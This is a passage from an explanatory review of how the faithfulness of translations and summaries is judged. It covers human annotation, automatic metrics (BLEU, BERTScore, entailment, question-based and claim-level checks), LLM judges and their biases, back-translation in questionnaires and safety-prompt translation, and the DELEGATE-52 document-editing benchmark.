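Mistakes by the models could also have produced this result, because wrongly rejecting a single sentence reduces the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues checked 492 sentences by hand and found that the models' error rates, though as high as 29%, were low enough for the comparison to hold.

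HaluEval, one of the two clear collections, is weaker evidence than it looks because its labels are based on where each summary came from rather than on an annotator's judgment. Its builders treated existing reference summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT generate the unfaithful ones. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within single sentences, using annotators' labels from two other collections, including Min and colleagues' MSumBench. Sentences that annotators had accepted sometimes contained an unsupported claim.

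They also reviewed summaries labeled faithful in which all five models had rejected the same sentence. Across the four collections, 61 of the 78 rejected sentences were unsupported. In one collection, 40% of the summaries labeled faithful had at least one sentence that all five models rejected, compared with 2% to 14% in the others. Such labels can distort the comparison they were collected for, because if annotators miss a single false sentence in a good summary, an automatic measure that catches it is penalized for disagreeing with them.

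The labels can also be too crude. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) adds two categories to the usual ones, one for statements whose support depends on knowledge from outside the source text and one for ambiguous statements. Annotators who can choose only "faithful" or "unfaithful" label such cases inconsistently.

### Letting the model go first

A language model can do the tedious work of searching for unsupported passages, leaving people to settle the doubtful cases. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, using two collections of news summaries that experts had already labeled. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each checked every summary for an unsupported passage and gave a reason. Any case where the two models and the existing label did not all agree could go to two human adjudicators, who settled 141 such cases.

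When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. Correcting the labels on the smaller collection raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2%. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that models detect subtle inconsistencies that expert annotators miss. Riley and colleagues similarly found that professionals overlook many errors on a first pass.

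The procedure favors the models, though. The adjudicators were two of the study's authors, and they saw the models' reasons but only a label from the original annotators. They initially agreed in 83% to 88% of cases. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided, and the models had two of the five votes. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the models and the original label agreed, so any errors they all missed are still in the data.

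Riley and colleagues tested whether people accept false error marks by planting marks on words that no annotator had objected to. On average, professionals left 13% of these marks unchanged in the Chinese–English set and 25% in the English–German set. Most did better than the average, but one kept 79%. Even so, when annotators started from a good model's marks, their results were closer to those that people had checked twice than when they started from nothing. A model's list of errors is therefore a useful starting point, provided that someone tests the reviewers with planted errors and keeps the model's verdict out of any vote.

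### Describing a change and judging it

Juliane House asks critics of a translation to separate linguistic description from judgment. They first compare the translation with the original and describe what has changed. Whether a change makes the translation worse depends on what the translation is for and what people expect of it. House thinks a description can support a judgment but not replace it.

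MQM combines these steps, because an annotator assigns a severity to each error and the formula then reduces everything to one number. Two annotators who give Rendering A scores of 36 and −44 have both seen that "must not" became "should" and differ only on how much harm this does, but from their scores alone they seem to disagree completely.

Description can be difficult too. Riley and colleagues' annotators often marked different stretches of text, so they disagreed about more than severity. Freitag and colleagues noticed that one annotator recorded fewer accuracy errors than the others but often marked text as awkward. People are likely to agree on a description when the question is narrow, as it was in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Most people who compare the archive rule with Rendering A will agree on whether A still requires written approval.

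Human labels can serve as ground truth for questions like that if the annotators have both texts and enough time for a second look. A single label for a whole summary is much less reliable because it doesn't show what the annotator noticed or how much error they would tolerate.

Annotators need a brief to judge how severe an error is. *MQM* (Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt, 2014) gives the example of a client who orders a translation from English into Korean, which has many levels of formality, without saying which level to use. Reasonable reviewers may then disagree sharply about the result. If a brief says that contractors will act on Rendering A, both annotators have a reason to rate "should" as a critical error. Without that brief, a researcher might average their scores of 36 and −44 and report −4, which reflects neither annotator's judgment of the text.

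## What do automatic measures of faithfulness measure?

Marking errors by hand is slow and requires both texts and a brief, so researchers who need to compare thousands of renderings usually score them with software. Each kind of software calculates a proxy for faithfulness. The table lists the main kinds and the notion of fidelity each is based on.

| Kind of measure | What the program compares | Notion of fidelity |
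|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU, ROUGE) | Words and phrases in the two texts | Likeness of form |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | Numerical representations of the words | Likeness of content |
| Learned quality estimation (COMETKiwi) | The two texts, scored as past raters would score them | Likeness of content, as those raters understood it |
| Entailment models | Each sentence of the rendering with the source text | Support |
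| Question answering | Answers drawn from each text to the same questions | Shared implications, usefulness to a reader |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Each small claim in the rendering with some body of evidence | Support |
| LLM judges | Whatever the prompt asks about | Whichever notion the prompt names |

### Counting shared words

BLEU, which dates from 2002, and ROUGE, from 2004, are the oldest of these measures still in common use. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and both normally compare an output with a reference, meaning a translation or summary that a person has written. Researchers mostly use ROUGE for summaries. In its basic form it is the share of the reference's n-grams that reappear in the output:

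ROUGE-n = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference.

BLEU is the traditional choice for machine translation. It starts from p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, B is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference.

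Nobody has written a reference for the archive rule, so the table compares each text with the source. The last row is the source with "not" deleted.

| Text | Words shared with the source text | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering A | 4 of 15 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Rendering B | 7 of 9 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Rendering C | 8 of 25 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Source text without "not" | 24 of 24 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Rendering C keeps the whole rule but gets the same BLEU score as A, because neither shares a four-word sequence with the source text. The text in the last row gets a nearly perfect score, even though it says contractors "must copy any file unless the records officer has approved the copy". BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of translations, where some of these scoring errors average out, but they don't average out when someone is checking a single rule.

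Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, add that such counts give a connective as much weight as a word that carries the facts. They cite several studies in which these measures correlated poorly with human judgments of factual correctness, and note that the measures remain popular.

### Embeddings and learned scores

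BERTScore (2019) does not require identical words. A language model called BERT converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its context. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how alike they are, with 1 as the maximum. For each of the m tokens x in the reference, the program finds the most similar token y in the output, and then it averages the results:

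recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Precision is the same calculation starting from the output, and the final score combines the two. "Approval" can now match "approved", and "prohibited" can partly match "must not", so Rendering C should score much higher than it did on BLEU. But "should" and "must" occur in similar contexts and probably have similar embeddings, which helps Rendering A as well. Malin and colleagues warn that two sentences about the same subject can have very similar embeddings and still state different facts.

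COMETKiwi, which Griebel and Underwood used on their 106 novels, needs no reference translation. A language model reads the source text and the translation together and outputs a score. Its developers trained the model to minimize the squared differences between its scores and human ratings. The score therefore predicts the rating those people would have given, even where they tended to overlook something. The model also doesn't take a brief as input, so Rendering B would get the same score as a door sign and as an instruction to contractors.

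Developers have trained such measures mostly on ratings of single sentences, and the measures have trouble with longer passages. In *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) took pairs of English translations of literary paragraphs and counted how often each measure gave the higher score to the translation that experts preferred. Guessing would match the experts about half the time. COMET-QE, a learned measure that uses no reference translation, matched them in 46.1% of cases in one collection and in 33.3% to 51.3% in another, depending on the source language.

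### Entailment in one direction and in both

Entailment models came into use because a summary can differ from its source in nearly every word and still say only things that follow from it. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses a typical procedure. A model called MiniCheck compares each sentence of the summary with the whole source document and labels it as entailed or not. The score is a simple fraction:

support = entailed sentences / all sentences in the summary.

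Rendering B is one sentence, and the source text entails it, so it scores 1/1. The missing ban on copying doesn't affect the score. Rendering C should pass too. Rendering A is also one sentence, but its label could go either way, depending on whether "office hours" follows from "between 9:00 and 17:00" and on how the model treats "should".

One remedy would be to require entailment in both directions. Rendering C would pass, or nearly pass, and B would fail. This is a reasonable test for a paraphrase, which is supposed to keep everything. But a true summary would always fail, because it leaves out information that does not follow from what it keeps. For example, if a source makes two independent claims, p and q, and a summary keeps only p, the source entails the summary, but the summary does not entail the source, because q does not follow from p.

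A brief can be used to define a test between these two, which requires a rendering to be both supported and complete. The rendering is supported if the source text entails all of it, and complete if it entails every unit the brief requires. B passes both parts under a brief for a door sign, but it is incomplete under a brief for contractors.

The direction of the test is easy to get wrong. A support check tests whether the source entails the generated text, but Malin and colleagues describe entailment-based evaluators as checking whether the generated text entails the source. A rendering that copied the archive rule in full and added "Contractors must wear a badge" would pass that reversed test, because it would still entail the whole rule.

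### Putting the same questions to both texts

If two texts contain the same information, a reader should be able to answer the same questions from either. Researchers tried this with human readers in the 1990s, but writing the questions and marking the answers took too much work. Language models can now do both. Fernandes and colleagues built a measure called TREQA on this idea. One model generates a set of questions Q about the source text or a reference translation, and a second model answers each question from that text and again from the translation under test. A further program rates how well the two answers match, which gives

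score = (1/|Q|) × Σ match(answer from the translation, answer from the original),

where |Q| is the number of questions and the sum runs over all of them. The rationale is practical, since a translation succeeds if its readers can use the information as well as readers of the original can.

On 180 cases from literary works, the best version of TREQA agreed with the experts' preference 65.0% of the time with a human reference translation, compared with 62.2% for COMET, a learned measure, and 52.2% for chrF, which counts shared strings of characters. Without a reference, TREQA's best result was 57.8%. In the second collection, prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark errors in the MQM style did better than any version of TREQA, with 54% to 62%. These margins are useful for ranking systems over many texts, but all of these methods are only a little better than chance at deciding which of two particular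 translations is better.

When the question-writing model was given the competing translations, it often copied its "correct" answers from whichever one came first, despite instructions to use the original. Regenerating the answers from the original largely removed this effect. Some questions also contained the translation errors they were supposed to expose.

Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, ask questions in both directions. A model writes yes-or-no questions from each text, all with the correct answer "yes", and then answers them from the other text with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Three scores follow:

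- Coverage = 100 − the percentage of the source text's questions that get "I don't know" from the rendering.
- Conformity = 100 − the percentage of the source text's questions that get "no" from the rendering.
- Consistency = 100 − the percentage of the rendering's questions that get "I don't know" from the source text.

The scores below are illustrative and based on an assumed set of questions: one for each of the eight units of the archive rule, three each from A and B, and eight from C.

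| Rendering | Coverage | Conformity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 100 | 67 |
| B | 38 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 |

This is the first measure described here that separates B from C for the right reason. But A gets perfect Conformity even though it weakens the ban, because it doesn't contradict it. The weakening shows up only in A's low Coverage, where it can't be distinguished from the missing hours. The scores also depend heavily on how the model words its questions. The answer to "Do contractors need approval before copying?" would probably be "yes" for both the source text and A, whereas the answer to "Is copying without written approval forbidden?" would be "yes" for the source text and "I don't know" for A.

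The formulas can also miss contradictions. Suppose a rendering says that spoken approval is enough. According to the source text, the answer to "Is spoken approval enough?" is "no", but the Consistency score drops only when the answer is "I don't know". The error lowers a score only if a question generated from the source text happens to cover the same point.

Raha and colleagues applied the framework to translations of 123 news documents into four languages, summaries of about 11,500 news articles, and notes from 120 clinical consultations. For the summaries, Consistency was above 98.6 for every model, while Coverage ranged from 42 to 59. For the clinical notes, one model had the highest Coverage (97.3) and another had the highest Consistency (95.8). They chose ten questions per text because smaller sets gave unstable scores. For one set of Japanese translations, the variance of Coverage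 fell from 32.7 with three questions to 9.9 with ten, and hardly fell further with twenty.

They then compared the framework's mismatches with errors that people had marked. In English–Japanese translations, 78.4% of the 852 errors that affected meaning had a corresponding mismatch, as did 23.3% of the errors that did not affect meaning. In news summaries, 65.7% of all errors had one. The share was 92.1% for wrong relations between things and 86.2% for wrong names or entities, but only 34.1% for coreference errors, where a word such as "they" refers to the wrong people.

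These are promising results for finding errors of fact. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote and answered the questions, and also decided whether each mismatch corresponded to a human-marked error. The percentages also measure only how often known errors produced a mismatch, not how often correct passages did. The clinical notes were not compared with expert error marks of this kind.

### Checking claim by claim

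A long sentence can be mostly right, and a single label for it hides the part that is wrong. Claim-by-claim measures therefore split the rendering into small claims, look for evidence for each, and report

supported claims / all claims.

Automatic measures of faithfulness give different results depending on which sources they use as evidence. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, applied four of these measures to summaries by people and by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the measures could search outside sources, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. When the measures could use only the source document, the human summaries of scientific papers scored below the models' average. Liu and colleagues explain that human writers more often add outside information on purpose, to give context, and the stricter check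 counts even true additions as errors. The stricter check is still the right one for a rule about faithfulness.

Splitting a text into claims can distort its meaning. If a program cuts the second sentence of the archive rule at "unless", one of the resulting claims is "Contractors must not copy any file". The rule allows copying with approval, so that claim is wrong. Rendering C could lose marks over a claim it does not make.

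Checking errors also accumulate across the sentences of a summary. Zhang and colleagues found that the most accurate of their five models mislabeled 10% to 14% of sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker wrongly rejects one supported sentence in ten and that these mistakes are independent. The probability that all eight sentences of a fully supported summary pass would then be 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so an auditor who requires every sentence to pass would send more than half of such summaries back for review.

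Other programs mark the unsupported words directly. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detectors on 6,461 outputs from summarization, translation and four other tasks, in which people had marked the unsupported words. It scored the detectors by F1, which is 1 for a detector with no misses and no false alarms.

| Detector and test | F1 for marked words |
|---|---|
| Detector fine-tuned on the RAGTruth dataset, all six tasks | 0.52 |
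| GPT-5-mini with a prompt and reasoning, all six tasks | 0.50 |
| RAGTruth detector on RAGTruth's own summaries | 0.84 |
| RAGTruth detector on FaithBench, summaries by ten newer models | 0.32 |
| GPT-5-mini on FaithBench | 0.39 |

The fine-tuned detector's lead is slight and somewhat unfair, since RAGTruth, on which it was trained, supplies about 41% of the benchmark. Its collapse on FaithBench is more useful to anyone choosing a tool, because it shows that a vendor's accuracy figure may apply only to texts like those in the training data. RAGTruth's training summaries contained few unsupported words, and the detector marked few words everywhere. Another detector, whose training examples nearly all contained errors, marked far too many.

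The score of 0.50 understates how well the prompted model did. Its marks overlapped with 75% of the passages that people had marked, though often with different boundaries. GPT-5.4 classified the passages the prompted model missed entirely and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators, but no expert checked that classification. Overgeneralization was the largest group among the rest, at 14%. Omissions don't appear in such a test, because a detector that marks words in the rendering has nothing to mark where content is missing, as in Rendering B.

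### Asking a model for a verdict

An LLM judge can apply any of these notions, and it needs no special training for each. The usual scoring method, called G-Eval, takes the probabilities P(s) that the model assigns to the scores 1 to 5 and calculates their weighted average:

score = Σ s × P(s).

If a judge gives Rendering A a probability of 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5 (invented figures), the score is 4.2. That number could reflect A's pleasant style, its omission of the records officer, or both.

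LLM judges agree with experts more on some properties than on others. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared two open models with experts on 320 news summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models reached 0.64 and 0.53 for consistency with the source, and 0.48 and 0.52 for keeping the important content. For fluency they did worse than chance, at −0.42 and −0.11. The prompt may partly explain this, since it penalized formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations predicted the experts' fluency ratings much better, at 0.56 and 0.60, so the activations contained information about fluency that the models' scores did not reflect.

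How well an automatic judge agrees with humans depends at least as much on who the human raters are as on which model is the judge, so a claim of agreement means little unless it specifies the raters. One collection of 1,600 summaries has ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. A judge 64 times larger than the smallest one tested agreed no better with the crowd workers. Each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the workers were not answering at random. But their scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarized it. The experts' scores predicted the crowd workers' scores as poorly as the judge's did.

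Even with good annotators, a high rate of agreement can mislead when most items are faithful. *EJAI* (2026) reports on 185 claims from a civic tool about data centers and environmental justice. Pairs of researchers agreed with each other on 88.6% of faithfulness labels. GPT-4o did better by the usual standard, agreeing with the researchers 90.0% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the much newer GPT-6-Astra. But GPT-4o marked only 3.8% of the claims as unsupported, while GPT-6-Astra marked 13.5% and the researchers gave that label 9.5% of the time. Someone screening documents before publication might well prefer the stricter model and accept its false alarms.

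*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives a starker example from a different task, in which people and models checked 130 descriptions of the goals encoded inside a model. The human annotators accepted 122 and rejected eight. GPT-5 agreed with them on 93.8% of the items but rejected only one of those eight. A program that accepted every description would have had the same rate of agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only slightly higher, at 96.2%, but it rejected six of the eight.

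### Length, order and family

LLM judges that compare two summaries have biases unrelated to faithfulness, such as a preference for longer summaries. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary's share fell to 57%.

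The order of the summaries then became the main problem. Swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Most judges favored whichever summary stood next to the article. Allowing the answer "equal" and making the judge consider each criterion separately cut the disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Zarei and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so this greater consistency doesn't show that the judges became more accurate.

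A bias toward a judge's own model family is harder to measure, because a judge may prefer answers from that family because they are good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing different judges on the same answers. The study collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, and no judge scored its own output. Answers from each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, token for token, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

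Those answers were replies to general prompts. For texts that have a source, the evidence is mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges against human labels, also found that most judges favored related models. *M-GATE* (2026) found a small preference when judges compared the meaning of sentences, nearly all of it in one of three judges. Zarei and colleagues found no preference in the one model that served as both summarizer and judge. Asking a judge only whether the source supports a claim probably leaves less room for favoritism than asking it to pick the better answer.

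Liu and colleagues excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries. The remaining model judges preferred the human-written summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, and human annotators did so in 66% to 90%. Both groups rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness, but rated several models' summaries as equally or more coherent. If model judges have a strong general bias toward machine-written text, it did not determine the result here.

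### Small words and long documents

The archive rule depends on "not", "must", "any" and "unless", and automatic measures are weak on words like these. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should not affect accuracy, then checked whether six measures still gave them the same scores. None was fully stable. Equivalent negations, such as "is not closed" for "is open", lowered UniEval's scores on all three collections. They also affected MiniCheck's scores, which were otherwise among the steadiest, especially on court judgments. Rendering C turns "must not ... unless" into "without ... is prohibited", so a measure with this weakness might give it a low score even though it is the best of the three renderings.

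Quantifiers cause the opposite error, where a sentence passes an entailment check but misleads readers. The source text arguably entails "They must not copy all files unless the records officer has approved it in writing", so the check can correctly pass that sentence. But most contractors would conclude from it that they may copy some of the files without asking.

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested how well models reason about obligation and permission. On 640 short inferences, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time without examples and 97% with one example of each pattern. Two-premise arguments were harder when they contained negation. Some models, for instance, accepted the invalid argument that first-year students must submit assignments, Mia isn't a first-year student, and so Mia need not submit them. A judge that reasons this way could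 pass a summary of the archive rule that adds "Staff may copy files freely", although the rule doesn't cover staff.

Plausibility also influenced the answers. GPT-4o got 94% of the single-premise items right when their content agreed with common sense and 72% when it did not, so a sensible-sounding rewrite of an odd rule may pass too easily. Ozeki and colleagues tested models from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer such errors. Answer keys for modal words are also hard to write. In one item, theirs treats "You can choose to take care of your health" as following from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o disagreed, arguably correctly, since "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional.

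The models that write renderings may add to the problem by using fewer words of obligation than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that human advice-givers used words such as "must" and "have to" about 48 to 51 times per 10,000 words, while eleven language models used them 13 to 34 times. These figures come from advice, where a gentle tone may be welcome, and not from paraphrases of rules, but they are still a reason to check directive force separately.

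Some checking schemes would skip instructions altogether. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) classifies commands and requests as sentences whose accuracy a checker cannot directly assess. That would include "Do not copy files without written approval", even though it renders half of the archive rule quite well. The rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* is a better model for instructions. Under it, the judge accepts a summary only if the claim keeps its original strength, and there is a separate label for hedging. With an equivalent rubric for rules, the judge would check whether a "must" in the original is still a "must" in the new version.

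Long source documents add a different difficulty, because many of the older measures can't process them whole. Mujahid and colleagues used a common workaround. For each summary sentence s, a program retrieves the K most similar source sentences, adds w neighboring sentences on each side to make passages d₁ to d_K, and keeps the best result:

score(s) = max over k of M(s, dₖ),

where M is the measure under test. The summary's score is the average over its sentences. On court judgments, widening the passages from w = 0 to w = 2 raised the average score from AlignScore, another trained measure, from 0.36 to 0.64. The summaries had not changed, so a pass mark of, say, 0.5 would mean nothing unless the auditor also fixed the size of the passages.

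Taking the maximum is risky when the source contains rules. If page 2 of a handbook bans copying and page 30 exempts public files, page 2 fully supports a summary that states only the ban, and the exemption on page 30 cannot lower the summary's score. Most of the measures also gave lower scores to broad claims that drew on many parts of a legal judgment or a story. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these claims, so some of the low scores may have been correct. But a good summary consists largely of broad claims, so a measure that gives them low scores will send many good summaries for review.

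### Which measures can flag a text, and can any clear one?

A measure is most useful for flagging when it points to something a person can look up, such as an unsupported sentence, a claim without evidence or a question that only one text answers. Overlap, embedding and learned scores don't do this, although an unusually low score can still be a reason to look at a text. In practice, BLEU can show that a text is faithful only if the text is a copy, since a score of 1 requires the same words in the same order.

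Clearing a text is harder because the errors that a measure misses are in the texts it passes. The best method that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 36.9% of clinical notes with an omission and 6.2% of intact ones. If 200 of 1,000 notes omitted something important, the method would flag about 124 notes, of which 74 (60%) would have an omission. It would pass the other 876, of which 126 (14%) would also have one. A flag therefore raises the probability of an omission from 20% to 60%, while a pass lowers it only to 14%.

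None of the measures described here is enough to establish that a whole text is faithful for every purpose, because each checks only some of the properties that a brief might require. A good entailment model or LLM judge might be enough to establish that a rendering is faithful on a single named point, such as a requirement for written approval. The auditor would first have to show that the judge catches that particular error, using texts other than the ones used to write its prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) follows this procedure, using 540 hand-labeled outputs to tune the judge's prompt and holding back another 108 to test it. The overall rate of agreement would not be enough to show that a judge catches a particular error, as GPT-5's results on the goal descriptions demonstrate.

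## Does converting a text back show that its meaning survived?

Only a person or program that can read both languages can compare a translation with its source. A health researcher who commissions a Korean translation of an English questionnaire may not know Korean. The usual solution is back-translation, in which a second translator puts the Korean back into English without having seen the original, and the researcher compares the two English texts.

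### Questionnaires and medical forms

The psychologist Richard Brislin made the method popular with *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970). The paper drew on experiments in Guam with students who spoke English and either Korean or one of eight Micronesian languages. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) describes this work in detail. Coulthard found 1,765 articles that cite Brislin's paper.

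Brislin's procedure starts with a source text that is easy to translate, written in simple sentences that repeat nouns and avoid metaphor. One bilingual person translates it, and a second translates the result back without seeing the original. Raters who know only the original language then list every difference they think would change the meaning. The researcher takes these differences to the translators, who correct the translation. Brislin also allowed changes to the original if a phrase would not translate well, but someone checking a translated contract can't change the original.

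Brislin thought an identical back-translation only suggests a good translation, and gave three reasons why the translation might still be bad. The two translators may share a habit, such as pairing "friend" with Spanish "amigo" although the words are not equivalent. The second translator may make sense of a bad translation and repair it. Or the first translator may have kept the grammar of the original, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless for questioning people who know only the target language.

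Suppose a depression questionnaire includes the question "Do you feel blue?" The literal Spanish, "¿Se siente azul?", is a question about a color, yet it translates back word for word as "Do you feel blue?" The sensible translation, "¿Se siente triste?", comes back as "Do you feel sad?", which a rater may mark as an error. Back-translating the archive rule could raise a similar false alarm. "No deben copiar" is a normal way to word a ban in Spanish, but a back-translator could write either "must not copy" or "should not copy". An auditor who got "should not" would suspect the fault in Rendering A, even though Spanish-speaking contractors had read an outright ban.

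In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr examined records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people repeated the comparison of originals and back-translations, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers also checked the translations themselves, and by their judgment back-translation had raised quite a number of false alarms and, more seriously, missed many problems.

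Coulthard argues that expert translators make back-translation unnecessary. He had two of them translate a questionnaire separately and then work toward a joint text. A back-translation of an early draft revealed no new problems and missed many that the pair had already discussed. But a second trial, with a simpler procedure, produced a poor translation because one translator turned out to lack either expertise or professionalism. A researcher who can't read the language can't easily know this in advance, so some independent check still seems necessary.

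That check could be a direct test of what readers understand. Brislin described one in which interviewers ask randomly chosen respondents "What do you mean?" after an answer. Bizarre explanations show that the translation has not conveyed the question. *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research*, which examined questionnaires for non-English-speaking cancer patients in Australia, concludes that good translations also depended critically on translators and researchers knowing the purpose of each item. A translator who thinks "blue" refers to poor circulation rather than sadness will translate it literally, and the back-translation will still say "blue".

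### Round trips in machine translation

When free translation programs appeared on the web, people began testing them by translating a text into a foreign language and back. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives examples of how this test misleads. One program turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese and then back into a perfect "tit for tat". The sentence "Select this link to look at our home page" became quite acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

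Somers ran two experiments to test whether averages over many sentences are reliable even if single sentences mislead. In the first, five free systems each translated four texts of about 100 sentences and then translated the results back. In the second, one system did the same with three easy texts, including *Goldilocks* and some weather forecasts, and three hard ones. Somers scored each forward translation against a human translation and each back-translation against the original. The table shows how closely the two scores agreed under BLEU and under an F-score, both of which reward matching words.

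| What the round trip should predict | Correlation, BLEU | Correlation, F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Which system translates best | −0.04 | 0.61 |
| Which text translates well | −0.31 | 0.59 |

Somers considered even the higher figures far from useful. When the programs of the time could not analyze a sentence, they translated it word for word. A second word-for-word translation usually recovered the original words, so even a bad translation could produce a good back-translation. Using several systems together does not solve the problem either, according to an earlier study that Aiken (2010) quotes.

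The result is partly due to BLEU. One sentence came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us" and still scored 0.59, because it contained about two thirds of the original words. Somers wanted to repeat the experiments with human ratings for this reason. The result also applies less to neural translation systems, which do not copy words in the same way. Their round-trip scores are a much better guide to average quality, though a single sentence can still come back intact from a bad translation.

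### Safety prompts in eleven languages

Developers mostly use English prompts to test whether models refuse harmful requests, and researchers who want the same tests in other languages often translate those prompts. If the translation softens a harmful request, a model that answers it may have done nothing wrong. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, compared several ways of checking for this. They used GPT-5-mini to translate seven English collections of safety prompts, conversations and mathematics problems into 11 languages.

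An unrelated translation system, NLLB-200, then translated samples back into English, and the researchers scored how closely they matched the originals with chrF++, a measure of shared wording. Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, compared each prompt with its translation and judged whether the intent was the same. It also labeled each text as harmful or benign without access to its versions in other languages. The table gives averages over the 11 languages for the four collections that went through all these checks.

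| Collection | Back-translation score (maximum 100) | Intent kept, both texts shown | Same label, texts shown separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 68.5 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 70.6 | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| XSTest | 68.9 | 99.7% | 90.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 63.9 | 99.7% | About 91% (calculated from the overall figure) |

Of the four collections, JBB-Behaviors has the best back-translation score but the lowest agreement on labels. Across all four, Gemma changed its label to benign after translation for 6.7% of the prompts it had labeled harmful in English.

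Most of these changes are probably Gemma's own mistakes. JBB-Behaviors and XSTest contain many borderline prompts. Across all four collections, Gemma agreed with the official labels for only 88.7% of the English originals and for 85.2% to 88.4% of the translations, depending on the language. Al Sahili and colleagues take the drop, at most 3.5 percentage points, as a rough indication of how many labels translation changed. No bilingual person has checked the prompts. The back-translations covered at most 100 items per collection and language, so the columns do not describe exactly the same items.

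The scores do show that the results of one check reveal little about the results of another. A researcher can't tell from an average of 70.6 for similar wording which requests have become harmless. Al Sahili and colleagues acknowledge that the side-by-side check was probably too lenient.

They also found that 274 prompts and other texts, 1.2% of the total, were still in English after "translation". A language-identification program detected them. These texts would probably have received excellent back-translation scores, since text that is still in English needs no changes on the way back.

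### DELEGATE-52

A round trip can also be made within one language if the edit is reversible. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville used reversible edits to test what happens to a document when someone repeatedly asks a language model to edit it. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each set comes with five to ten editing tasks.

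Every task has a forward instruction and a backward one. In one example, the model receives the accounts of a non-profit organization and splits them into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one list in date order. If s is the original document and M(s; x) is what the model produces from s and instruction x, then

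t = M(s; forward instruction) and ŝ = M(t; backward instruction).

A perfect model returns ŝ with the same content as s. The researchers chained ten round trips, which makes 20 interactions, and compared the result with the original after each trip. The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ after k/2 round trips),

where sim runs from 0 to 1, reported below as a percentage.

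Laban and colleagues wrote a separate similarity program for each field. The recipe program first sorts the text into ingredients, quantities, units, steps and tips. It then compares the parts, giving 40% of the weight to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, and neither does reordering the ingredients. Changing 200 g to 800 g does lower it, although only one character is different.

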